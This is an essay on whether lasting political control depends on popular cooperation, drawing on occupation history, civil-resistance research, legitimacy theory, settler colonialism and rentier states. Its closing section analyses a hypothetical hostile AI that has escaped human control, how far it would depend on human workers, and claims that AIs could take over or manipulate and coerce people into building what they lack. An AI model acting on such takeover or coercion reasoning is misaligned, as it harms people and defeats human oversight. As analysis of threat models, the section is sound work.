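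Liberman thought modernity might help the invader. People in an industrial city depend on wages and on food from elsewhere, so whoever controls the jobs and ration cards can put pressure on nearly everyone. A modern state also has police files and a central bank that a conqueror can take over. *Vassals can be good for you*, a review of his book in Times Higher Education, gives his overall estimate that an unwilling vassal is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally.

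White reports in *The Long Shadow of Vichy* that France's occupation payments came to more than a quarter of its gross domestic product each year, or more than a full year's output over four years. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* calculates that paying for this required the French to consume 16 percent less for twenty years. The economic historian Alan Milward estimated that Germany's revenue from all the countries it occupied equalled 40 percent of its own tax revenue, and that France supplied 42 percent of the occupation revenue.

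Germany's extraction of resources from occupied France is strong evidence that a ruler doesn't need willing subjects, since very few of the French had chosen to help Germany win the war, but it is much weaker evidence that he doesn't need their cooperation. The 1940 armistice made France pay the costs of its own occupation. The French treasury and central bank found the money, and the Germans spent it on goods that French workers made and French railways carried. White credits the steady flow of resources to collaboration by the remaining political and business elite and passive acquiescence by most other people. Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and White, whose research The Wilson Quarterly (2008) summarised, thought the payments were probably the most that an occupier can extract "when a state is left intact".

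The occupier used the same apparatus for its worst purposes. In July 1942 thousands of French police officers arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris for deportation. A ruler's dependence on local cooperation protects people only if those whose help he needs are willing to refuse it, and they may not be the people he wants to harm.

Refusing to cooperate with an occupier was possible, but hard to keep up. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, to collect unpaid war reparations. They needed German miners to produce the coal, but the miners stopped working for them, as did railwaymen and officials. The strikers still had to eat, so the German government printed money to support them. Output collapsed, and so did the currency. The government gave up the campaign in September, and the mine owners soon agreed to deliver coal.

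An occupier could also lose people's cooperation by pushing them too far. When Germany began drafting large numbers of Frenchmen to work in its factories, many went into hiding, and some joined the Resistance. Germany also got much less out of occupied Soviet territory than out of France, although it treated the Soviet population far more brutally. Brutality is only one possible reason, because the retreating Soviet army had removed or destroyed a lot of industry and the front was never far away.

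Liberman believed that occupied Europe might still be working for the Nazis if the Allies had not come to the rescue and the German army had remained loyal and brutal. He may have been right, but even in his bleakest case, hundreds of thousands of German soldiers would have had to keep obeying orders. So the fifth premise should claim only that lasting control needs people to keep doing their jobs, whether because they believe in the ruler or because they have children to feed.

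### What happens when people stop cooperating

If rulers depend on cooperation, they should struggle to keep control when enough people withdraw it. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), they included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants and counted a campaign as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. They found that more than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones.

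Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, later extended the count to 565 campaigns that had ended by 2019:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Chenoweth's explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, so they are better able to win over the people the government relies on. In Serbia in 2000, police officers in Belgrade ignored an order to fire on a crowd demanding that President Slobodan Milošević leave power. Some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions led many white business owners to support the movement against apartheid.

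Other researchers doubt that nonviolent campaigns have such a large advantage. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's eight main statistical models and found that nonviolence had no significant effect of its own in three of them. He also pointed out that historians are more likely to overlook a failed protest movement than a failed war. Fabrice Lehoucq had identified 13 campaigns missing from the South American data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main finding. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, also found no clear basis for a large nonviolent advantage, but no evidence that nonviolence backfires.

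These criticisms are weaker against the claim that rulers depend on cooperation. That claim doesn't require peaceful campaigns to succeed more often than armed ones, since rebels also need people to hide them, feed them and desert to them. All three models in which Dworschak found no significant effect adjust for the number of participants. If peaceful campaigns win because they are bigger, this adjustment would remove part of their advantage. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), which added nineteenth-century campaigns and others that the original data had missed, still found that 48 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Many governments have fallen to people with few weapons, though we can't say whether more weapons would have helped.

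The later fall in success rates is a harder test of this argument. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 percent of the time from 2010 to 2019, when violent campaigns succeeded only 8 percent of the time. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010.

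In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s but 1.3 percent after 2010, and organisers had come to rely on street marches instead of strikes. This fits fairly well with the claim that governments depend on everyday cooperation, because a strike by power workers withdraws labour the government needs and a Sunday march does not.

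By 2025 Chenoweth was emphasizing the role of the security forces more, because they now change sides less often. Governments have trained soldiers and police to resist protesters' appeals, and have purged officers whose loyalty they doubt. Some bring in foreigners, who are unlikely to have relatives among the protesters. Chenoweth had earlier observed that governments almost always gave way once 3.5 percent of the population joined a campaign's largest event. In 2011, Bahrain's monarchy survived a movement larger than that with the help of Saudi troops.

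The claim that rulers depend on cooperation can be tested only if it specifies in advance whose cooperation matters. Otherwise, whenever a ruler survives, one can say that he must have kept the cooperation he needed, and no evidence could count against the claim. The groups most likely to matter are the security forces and the workers who keep the ruler's revenue coming in, who together may be a small part of the population.

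A ruler who doubts his own soldiers can use foreign troops, but then he depends on whoever sent them. When Syrians rose up in 2011, President Bashar al-Assad responded with military force and later chemical weapons, and he held on for more than a decade with Russian and Iranian help. In late 2024, while both countries were busy with other wars, rebels attacked. Much of Assad's army stopped fighting, and Damascus fell in less than two weeks.

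## Whether lasting control needs legitimacy

The fifth premise is that lasting control needs the cooperation of many people, but it leaves open why they cooperate. A stronger version would add that enough of them must believe the ruler has a right to their obedience. Social scientists call this belief legitimacy. People can hold it without approving of the ruler, so even a cruel government has legitimacy if people think they owe it obedience.

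The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, described three grounds for believing that a ruler is legitimate. People may obey an official because the law gives him his office (legal authority), a king because his family has always ruled (traditional authority), or a prophet or war hero because they think he has extraordinary gifts (charismatic authority). A charismatic leader who keeps failing is likely to lose his authority.

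### Telling belief from other reasons to obey

A shopkeeper who pays her taxes may not believe any of this. She may be afraid of the inspector, pay out of habit, or want to please the government because it buys from her shop. Or she may resent the tax but pay because she expects everyone else to, and doesn't want to be the only person the police come for.

In calm times, a tax office can't tell whether people pay out of fear, out of habit, because others pay, or because they believe the government has a right to tax. But if the inspectors disappear, a shopkeeper who pays out of fear will stop. One who pays because others do will stop when she hears that the whole street has stopped. One who believes in the government's right to tax will probably keep paying for a while in both cases. Habit is harder to distinguish from belief because it also survives without inspectors, but it doesn't help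 much when a ruler asks for something new, such as a war tax.

Weber recognized that obedience doesn't prove people believe a ruler is legitimate. They may fake loyalty to get ahead, he wrote, or submit because they are helpless and have no acceptable alternative.

### The belief of the ruler's staff

Weber illustrated a ruler's dependence on his staff with a Bedouin chief who takes payments from caravans passing his stronghold. The chief can collect the money even if the merchants think he has no right to it, but only if he has followers who will stop the caravans. If a ruler and his guards share strong interests and the subjects are helpless, Weber wrote, the system can "drop even the pretence of a claim to legitimacy". Even then, he thought, the staff's reasons for accepting the ruler's authority mattered a great deal.

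Weber considered a ruler's hold on his staff relatively unstable if it rested only on material interests such as pay. One reason is that a guard who works only for money will stay only if he expects the ruler to keep paying him. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to a rich senator, Didius Julianus. About two months later a rival general marched on Rome, and the guards abandoned Julianus. Guards who thought he was the rightful emperor might have fought for him even when he looked likely to lose.

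Other motives can hold a staff together in a crisis. Officers who have committed crimes for a ruler may fight on because they expect punishment if he falls, and members of a privileged minority may fear losing everything. *Illegitimacy, Political Stability, and the Erosion of Alliances* examines South Africa's National Party, which governed from 1948 to 1994 despite a crisis of legitimacy at home and a worldwide movement against apartheid. Most black South Africans had no vote and rejected the party's right to rule, but white voters kept re-electing it and white officers commanded its army and police. Many of these voters and officers believed in the system and benefited from it, so it is hard to say whether belief or self-interest mattered more.

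### Arendt's claim that violence cannot create power

In *On Violence*, the philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) argued that rule requires more than force. She defined power as the human ability to act together, which belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group does. Violence depends on tools instead of numbers, so one person with a machine gun can hold off hundreds. "Violence can destroy power," she wrote, but "it is utterly incapable of creating it."

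Her main evidence was the history of revolutions, in which governments with far better weapons than their subjects fell once soldiers stopped obeying. Like Sharp, she thought even rule by terror depends on helpers. She argued that slave owners kept control of slaves who outnumbered them because the owners stood by one another. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by letting one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button.

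Arendt's argument supports the need for legitimacy less than it first appears to, because part of it follows from her definitions. *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power*, which defends her, describes power and violence as conceptually distinct and even antithetical. If power means people acting together by consent, a gun can't create it. But a ruler may be satisfied with obedience, and Arendt herself said that a gun produces "the most instant and perfect obedience".

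Arendt's historical examples, like Hume's, mostly concern the ruler's helpers. Slaves, for example, didn't have to believe in slavery for their masters to control them. She also thought that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre and submission if he had faced Stalin or Hitler, and that governments with almost no support can survive for a long time if nobody tests their strength. Stonebridge, in her introduction to a new edition of *On Violence*, writes that violence can occupy a country and silence its citizens but never produce "genuine or lasting political power". Historical evidence can show whether power based on violence lasts, but whether it is genuine depends on the definition of power.

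Arendt thought Stalin's officials relaxed the terror after his death because continuing it would have paralysed the country. Her argument is that terror also harms the ruler who uses it, which suggests a more modest case for legitimacy.

### Legitimacy as a saving

Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, accept that a government can rule by coercion alone. They argue that legitimacy makes ruling easier, because a government without it has to spend more on watching people and enforcing its orders.

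The political scientist Margaret Levi calls partly willing obedience "quasi-voluntary compliance". In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (2019), she explains that people comply in this way when they do what the law requires because they trust the government and feel obliged to obey. They also want evidence that the government can punish those who don't contribute. So some force remains necessary, partly to reassure willing taxpayers that their neighbours are paying too.

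Levi calls a government trustworthy if it keeps its promises, acts fairly and delivers services. A ruler who keeps his promises of restraint may therefore need to make fewer threats later. But Levi thinks legitimacy also requires a widely accepted justification for who holds power. An occupier that ran good hospitals might earn people's trust without persuading them that it had any right to be there.

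Levi, Audrey Sacks and Tom Tyler tested part of this argument with a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. They found considerable evidence that people were more willing to defer to the police, courts and tax department if they considered the government trustworthy and fair. But the survey relied on what people told interviewers and did not measure whether they paid their taxes.

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the social psychologist Tyler surveyed 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents by telephone in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later. Interviewers asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. They also asked how likely people thought they were to get caught, whether they considered these acts wrong, and how far they felt obliged to obey the authorities. The second interview let Tyler check whether people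 whose views had changed also behaved differently.

Tyler's *Obeying the Law in America* found that personal morality had the strongest effect on whether people obeyed the law, legitimacy the second strongest, and the risk of punishment the weakest. The book's publisher says that people obey the law because they believe it is legitimate, not because they fear punishment, but Tyler's ranking doesn't support a claim that strong.

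Most people have moral reasons not to rob or kill their neighbours, whoever governs them, so a conqueror who keeps the old laws against theft and murder can expect most people to obey them without being forced. He can't expect morality to make people obey a law that makes them work in his mines.

Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, praised Tyler's data but warned that other causal explanations might fit them equally well. Hamilton also suspected the findings might apply only to stable, prosperous democracies, because fair procedures may not keep people patient when food is short.

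The study also can't show what a ruler could achieve with much more surveillance, since people who dropped litter in Chicago were unlikely to get caught. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, cites an estimate that the risk of punishment has little or no effect below about 30 percent. He describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until drivers realised the risk was still low. Tyler accepts that a ruler with enough power and surveillance can get immediate compliance, but the ruler then has to keep up the surveillance indefinitely.

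### The cost of watching people

A simple calculation shows how large the saving could be. A hypothetical country has 10 million adults who each owe $1,000 a year in tax, and some of them pay only if an officer watches them. Each officer costs $40,000 a year and can watch 50 people, so watching one person costs $800 a year. The table assumes that the ruler knows whom to watch.

| | One tenth pay only if watched | Nine tenths pay only if watched |
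|---|---|---|
| People to watch | 1 million | 9 million |
| Officers needed | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| Cost of officers | $0.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Tax collected | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Left for the ruler | $9.2 billion | $2.8 billion |

The more willing population is worth an extra $6.4 billion a year to the ruler, but he can still make money from the unwilling one. Legitimacy would account for only part of the difference, because people also pay without supervision out of habit or a sense of right and wrong.

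The result depends heavily on the cost of surveillance. If watching one person cost $1,200, more than the tax it brought in, the ruler would do better to watch nobody. He would then collect $9 billion from the willing population but only $1 billion from the unwilling one. That might not be enough to pay his army, so legitimacy, which otherwise only saves money, can become necessary for a ruler with limited means. If machines reduced the cost to $80, he would keep about $9.9 billion from the willing population and $9.3 billion from the unwilling one, and people's beliefs would make little difference to his income.

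The ruler may also not know whom to watch. Watching everyone at the original price would cost $8 billion. With the willing population, he would do better to watch nobody and lose a tenth of his taxes, but with the unwilling one, he would have to watch everybody and would keep only $2 billion. Legitimacy can help here too because, according to Tyler, people who respect the authorities are more likely to report crimes and identify criminals.

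The officers may need watching as well. If nine tenths of the 180,000 officers work only under supervision, the ruler needs another 3,240 people to watch them, about 60 to watch those supervisors, and one or two to watch the 60. This adds less than 2 percent to the cost. But only the ruler is above the last few supervisors, and he can't watch them all day. They need some other reason to obey him, so Weber's point about the staff still applies to a ruler who can afford to watch everyone else.

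### Governments that people obey without believing in them

In August 1968 Soviet tanks ended an attempt at political reform in Czechoslovakia. People there resisted almost entirely without weapons. Arendt thought ruling the country by violence would be difficult but not impossible. Hard-line communists then governed for about twenty years and lost power within a few weeks in late 1989.

The economist Timur Kuran's theory can explain both the long survival of such governments and their sudden fall. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes people's private preferences from the ones they express in public, and calls hiding the private ones "preference falsification". The Czech playwright Václav Havel had described a greengrocer who displays a communist slogan in his shop window. He doesn't care about the slogan, but it keeps him out of trouble, and everyone who passes sees another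 person obeying.

In Kuran's model, people choose a side by weighing the rewards and punishments for supporting it against the discomfort of pretending. They ignore which side they want to win, because one person's choice will hardly affect the outcome. Let x be how strongly someone privately prefers the opposition, from 0 to 1, and S the share of public support they expect it to have. They side with the opposition when:

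**F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)**

F and f are the benefits of publicly supporting the opposition and the government, respectively, and each benefit grows as its side becomes more popular. N is the satisfaction of being honest about one's views. People who hate the government have a high x, so they join the opposition while it is still small. Those who dislike it only a little wait until joining is safer.

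A street with ten residents shows how this can produce a sudden revolt. They all want the ruler gone, but only the first is willing to protest alone. The second and third will each join if they see two people protesting, the fourth if she sees three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to see nine. At first, only the first resident protests. Then the police beat the second resident's brother, and she decides that one other protester is enough. Once she joins, there are two protesters, so the third joins, then the fourth, until all ten are in the street. The ruler was almost as unpopular the day before, but nobody could see this because only one resident was protesting.

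Kuran used this idea to explain why revolutions surprise even people with good information. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. In spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, leading the opposition from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe, where people who hid their hostility gave their governments an "aura of invincibility". In a survey in early 1990, 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

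We can't tell from the theory how long a hated government can last. Kuran studied governments that fell, and governments that people hate but never overthrow are harder to identify. It is also hard to know how many people believed in a government before it fell, because afterwards its supporters have good reason to say they always opposed it. In Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union's unwillingness to send tanks again probably did more to start the revolutions than any sudden loss of belief.

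Marquez (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, argues that legitimacy explains much less than social scientists think, because they use the term for several different causes of obedience. By contrast, The Loop's *Why autocrats’ strategies of legitimation are worth studying* argues that dictators' efforts to justify their rule help keep them in power. Dictators do put a lot of effort into parades and staged elections, but a parade can help a ruler even if nobody in the crowd believes in him, because it makes each spectator think everyone else is still obeying.

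### How much belief a ruler needs

The fifth premise therefore shouldn't require most of the population to see the ruler as legitimate. Apartheid lasted for more than four decades without such belief, and communist rule in much of Eastern Europe probably did too. Legitimacy among the population mainly reduces the amount of surveillance and force a ruler needs, although a ruler who lacks the resources for those may need legitimacy to stay in power.

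The requirement is stricter for the ruler's staff, because some of them have to carry out orders when nobody is watching and when the ruler looks likely to lose. Belief in the ruler's right to command gives them a reason to do so, but a shared interest in the system or fear of revenge may be enough. So the evidence supports the need for a loyal core, but doesn't show that its loyalty must come from that belief.

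Replacing belief with fear also makes it harder for a ruler to judge how much force he needs, because he can't tell how many people want him gone when they are afraid to say so. In June 1978, seven months before he fled, the Shah still thought the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe who would not appeal to most Iranians.

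## Attackers that do not need the population they attack

Even a ruler whom everyone hates usually wants people to keep working, paying and obeying. Some attackers want none of this from the people they attack. For example, an attacker may want a river valley for his own farmers. The second premise, that political control consists in other people's actions, does not limit such attackers.

### Who supplies what the attacker wants

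One way to test how much an attacker depends on a population is to list what he wants, then check which of those things the population supplies and whether anyone else could supply them.

Suppose a company with a private army seizes an island to grow sugar. The land is already there, so nobody has to supply it. The company needs workers to cut the cane, but it could ship them in. Only the islanders know which streams run dry in summer, so the company needs their help for about a year. After that, it needs them only to leave the plantation alone.

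Attackers want roughly four kinds of thing from a population:

| What the attacker wants | What the population has to supply | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | One act by a few people with authority | Compliance and a believable promise of restraint |
| Labour or taxes | Work or payments, day after day | Compliance, a believable promise and lasting cooperation |
| No interference | Inaction | A believable promise, or enough guards to do without one |
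| The people gone | Nothing, if he removes them by force | The means to remove them |

An attacker who wants a government to make a particular decision often doesn't need administrators. The United States and Britain, for example, didn't have to govern Libya to get it to hand over the two Lockerbie suspects. But all five premises apply to an attacker who wants labour or taxes, for as long as he wants them.

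An attacker who wants only to be left alone needs much less. If he protects his plantation with a threat, people must believe they will be safe if they stay away. Because this is deterrence, that promise is easier to believe. He doesn't need people to believe anything if his guards and fences can keep them out whatever they decide.

The premises about compliance, restraint and cooperation still apply to an attacker who wants the people gone, unless he uses brute force throughout. "Leave by Friday or we will burn the village" is a compellent threat, which works only if the villagers comply. They have little reason to leave if they expect soldiers to kill them on the road.

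People an attacker needs may still be in danger if he can replace them. Suppose a conqueror collects $10 million a year from a valley's farmers and spends $4 million on guarding them, which leaves him $6 million. Settlers from his own country would pay him $5 million in rent and need no guards, so he earns more by keeping the farmers. If the farmers go on strike and his revenue falls to $8 million, he is left with $4 million and would earn more from the settlers, unless driving the farmers out is expensive. Withdrawing cooperation, which Sharp recommended against rulers, can therefore backfire on the people who do it if their ruler has somebody else to do the work.

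### Colonies that wanted labour and colonies that wanted land

Colonial history offers much evidence on these differences, because some colonisers lived off the people they conquered, as the British did in India, while others mainly wanted their land. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Patrick Wolfe (2006) argued that settler colonies follow a "logic of elimination", in which they try to dissolve the native society and build a new one on its land.

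Wolfe thought this logic had sometimes led to genocide but was distinct from it. Settlers could also eliminate a people by absorbing them. Australian authorities, for example, took generations of Aboriginal children from their families to make them part of white society. This still required some cooperation from the officials who took the children and the schools or families that brought them up.

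The American South in the early nineteenth century is a particularly clear example, because the same society wanted land from one population and labour from another. *The Settler Complex* (Wolfe, 2013) describes how the United States uprooted some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws to make way for white settlement and cotton. The settlers had little use for these peoples' labour. Slaveholders moved hundreds of thousands of black people in to work the soil. They had a financial reason to keep these people alive, and the enslaved population continued to grow after the country stopped importing slaves in 1808. The slaveholders' need for labour made the enslaved population more likely to survive, but it also gave slaveholders a reason never to free them.

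Settlers often began by trying to make Native people work for them. Wolfe thinks they usually gave up because Native workers could escape to people who would shelter them, because imported diseases killed so many, and because it was unwise to depend on a population they were trying to eliminate. The founder of New Orleans, Jean-Baptiste Le Moyne de Bienville, suggested exchanging local Native people for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean. The Native people couldn't run away from an island, and he expected the Africans to be too afraid of the surrounding Native population to run away in Louisiana.

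Settlers also benefited from work that native people had already done. Aboriginal Australians had used fire to create grassland, which made good pasture, and settlers elsewhere took over orchards and whole cities. An attacker can seize the results of past work without the population's cooperation, so the people who made a place valuable may still have no influence over someone who wants to take it.

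Wolfe's critics object that real colonies don't divide neatly into those that exploit native people and those that eliminate them. Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, argues that Wolfe generalised from Australia, where the violence was extreme and nearly all the settlers were British. In Kenya, the British settler state relied on African labour, and some Kikuyu leaders forced their own people to provide it. In Palestine, large Jewish growers employed tens of thousands of Palestinians because they were cheaper, and labour Zionists criticised the growers for it. Englert (2020), in *Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession*, also points out that settler colonies used both exploitation and elimination, and that some moved from one to the other.

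Schayegh also objects that colonies with few settlers could be just as deadly. King Leopold II of Belgium owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908 and wanted its people's labour, but his managers extracted it so violently that hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, died. An employer who needs workers still has little reason to keep his current ones alive if he expects to find more in the next village.

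In German South West Africa, now Namibia, officials disagreed about what to do with the Herero. After the Herero rebelled in 1904, General Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops to drive them out of the colony or shoot them. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had objected that the colony needed the Herero as herders and labourers. The government in Berlin withdrew Trotha's order after two months, but by then a great many Herero had died in the desert. The Germans put survivors in forced labour camps, where many more died.

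These cases support applying the test to each aim separately rather than sorting whole colonies into types. They also suggest that an attacker's need for labour is poor protection for the population, because he may decide that he wants something else more or can get the labour elsewhere.

### Rulers who live on oil

A ruler can also need less from his people without wanting to remove them. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government that gets much of its income from abroad, usually by selling oil. Such a government doesn't need to collect much tax, so it should depend less on taxpayers' cooperation.

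Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and concluded that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become a democracy since 1960. The most common explanation is that oil money lets a ruler lower taxes while spending more on public services and on favours for possible rivals. People may also watch a government more closely when they are paying for it. In a field experiment in the Indonesian district of Blora, a treatment about taxation led people to monitor officials more, but one about windfall income did not.

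Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the connection between oil and dictatorship. They compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and found that the connection disappeared or even reversed. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that oil began to help dictators only after the 1970s, when many governments took over foreign oil companies and started to receive most of the money. Using the same data, they overturned Haber and Menaldo's result by allowing oil to have a different effect after 1980.

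Their reply makes sense if the effect depends on who receives the money, since oil that enriches a foreign company doesn't free a ruler from needing taxes. But it also narrows the claim, and Smith and Waldner narrow it further in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, where they argue that any such effect is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they think researchers may be misled by looking at the small oil states that survived. When Smith and Waldner corrected for this, they found no evidence that oil prevents democracy.

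More recent work has not settled the question. According to the University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing*, a study of 1,255 leaders between 1950 and 2010 found that giant oil discoveries made leaders safer only where democracy was weak. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* found that a huge discovery in Guyana had not transformed politics there in the way the theory predicts. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, judged that researchers were perhaps further from agreement than a decade earlier.

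Oil wealth is therefore only weak evidence that rulers become safer when they need less from their people. Even if the effect is real, the usual explanation is that oil-rich rulers spend a lot of money to keep people content, since they still need their subjects not to rebel even though they may not need their taxes.

He also needs people to produce the oil. Smith and Waldner quote the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who explained the Iranian revolution by saying that the Shah relied on oil and "did not rule through, or in alliance with, any independent social class". In late 1978 Iran's oil workers went on strike, and production fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than half that. The Shah could manage without most Iranians' taxes, but this made him more dependent on a much smaller group of workers, whose strike could do him more damage than millions of taxpayers could.

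### Dependence on one's own side

Every human attacker has needed cooperation from his own side, even when he needed none from the population he attacked. Generals need soldiers, soldiers need food and ammunition, and a government that wants to settle conquered land needs people who will move there.

Wolfe notes that settlers talked a lot about their own hard work but relied heavily on other people's. They brought workers with them, including slaves, convicts and indentured labourers, usually under some form of compulsion. Planters in Queensland imported Fijians so that they wouldn't have to rely on Aboriginal people. In Fiji, colonisers had dismissed Fijians as unfit for work and brought in South Asians instead. The planters still had to control their workers, but these workers were now far from home.

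Leaders also had to keep free settlers loyal. Wolfe cites the historian Edmund Morgan's argument that slavery helped the leaders of colonial Virginia avoid trouble from discontented poor whites. Many immigrants had come to America hoping to own land, and Wolfe argues that satisfying them required continually taking more territory from Native peoples. The leaders' dependence on settlers therefore made things worse for Native peoples.

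In other cases, people on an attacker's own side have held him back, but such efforts can fail. According to Schayegh, humanitarian campaigners in Britain called for the protection of Aboriginal people in Australia in the 1830s and 1840s. The campaign did not stop the violence, perhaps because those who wanted restraint were in London, far from the people on the frontier who wanted land.

French settlers in Algeria depended on outsiders much more. When the war for independence began in 1954, the country had about a million Europeans and more than eight times as many Muslims, so the settlers needed the French army. The army used systematic torture and confined some two million peasants in camps. But in January 1961, about three quarters of those who voted in a French referendum approved self-determination for Algeria. In 1962 France agreed to leave, and most of the settlers fled within months.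 They could still hurt Algerians, but they had lost the support of the French voters and soldiers who kept them in power.

Algerians had helped bring this about by making the war long and painful for France. If an attacker doesn't need his victims, they can still try to influence the people he does need. They may be able to persuade his soldiers to desert, his suppliers to stop selling to him, or his voters to abandon the war. This is harder when those people expect a share of what he takes, as settlers usually do.

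### False promises from an attacker bent on destruction

An attacker who intends to kill people whatever they do may still find it useful to promise to spare them. His victims may comply even if they doubt the promise, because refusing looks worse, just as people hand their wallets to robbers they don't trust. Suppose they think that fighting gives them a 5 percent chance of survival, and that an offer of safety is 90 percent likely to be a lie. Surrender then seems to give them a 10 percent chance, twice that of fighting.

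The attacker doesn't have to deceive everyone. If a thousand prisoners could overpower their guards only if at least 600 acted together, the guards would be safe once 401 decided to wait. Promising to spare some of the prisoners might be more effective than promising to spare them all, because each could hope to be among those spared and would have a reason not to join a revolt.

In July 1942 the German authorities in Warsaw announced that they would resettle the Jews of the ghetto in the east. They exempted several groups, including people who worked for German firms, and many others tried desperately to get work papers. The Germans later offered three kilograms of bread and one of jam to those who came forward. The trains went to the death camp at Treblinka, where the Germans murdered about 265,000 people from the ghetto in roughly two months.

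Many people boarded the trains because they were starving, and police dragged others from their homes. Trust in the Germans was not why most people went, but the promises gave people reason to hope and wait, and divided those with papers from those without. By early 1943, few of those still in the ghetto believed the promises. When German forces came to empty the ghetto that April, Jewish fighters held out for almost a month, though hardly any of them expected to survive.

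The lie made the killing easier, but the Germans had enough force to carry it out anyway. A weaker attacker might need his victims to believe him, because he would lose if they all resisted at once. Until he has divided them or built up his strength, he depends on their inaction, much like an attacker who wants only to be left alone.

False promises also work less well as people learn what happened to those who accepted them, so the attacker has to hide the results or finish before the news spreads. That news also hurts coercers who mean to keep their word, because their targets can't easily tell a sincere promise from a false one.

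## An AI attacker that still depends on people

Every human attacker has needed followers. A hostile AI, meaning one that has escaped human control and acts on goals that conflict with people's, might eventually need only machines. But if one appeared today, it would depend on the people it was threatening. It would stop running without electricity, and people operate the power stations, mine the raw materials for its chips and repair the chipmaking machines.

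An AI can be said to want or promise things without settling whether it has an inner life. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does. That is enough for bargaining theory, which is used only to predict how each side will behave.

### What AI would need to survive without people

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined "self-sufficient AI" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a set of AI systems with enough machinery to go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house the chips. To keep growing, the AI systems would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more power stations.

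AI systems could have all the skills needed to sustain themselves and still not be self-sufficient, because they had too few machines. If people were still maintaining the power stations by hand when they died, the electricity might fail before the AI could build robots to take over the work.

Globaia's interactive map, *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, traces the supply chain through 13 countries and more than 60 companies. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that industry leaders increasingly see skilled labour as a limit on expansion, as much as chips and power, because building data centres requires electricians, pipefitters and welders.

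Cotra argues that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. But she thinks they could plausibly take over the world while still depending on people for important physical work. They could also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (*Asterisk*, 2026), Cotra debated when AI might become self-sufficient with Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology for *Understanding AI*. She thought it was more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate was fifty years, and he gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never happening.

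They disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet because their software isn't good enough, so better AI could make the existing bodies much more productive. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind human ones. A human hand has many touch sensors, a cut finger heals, and a person can work for decades. A robot would be much less useful if it had to go back to the factory every week to replace a worn-out elbow motor.

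Lee also expects the last 1 percent of the work to be the hardest to automate. It is often cheaper to pair a specialised machine with a person who brings it parts and repairs it than to build a robot that can do everything. If a mine in Chile needs somebody for that 1 percent, the person has to be at that mine. Jobs like this exist all over the world, and he thinks that together they require a lot of people.

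He then asked how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it could take decades, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, since they can't get enough chips. She also expects AI to become much better at working out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

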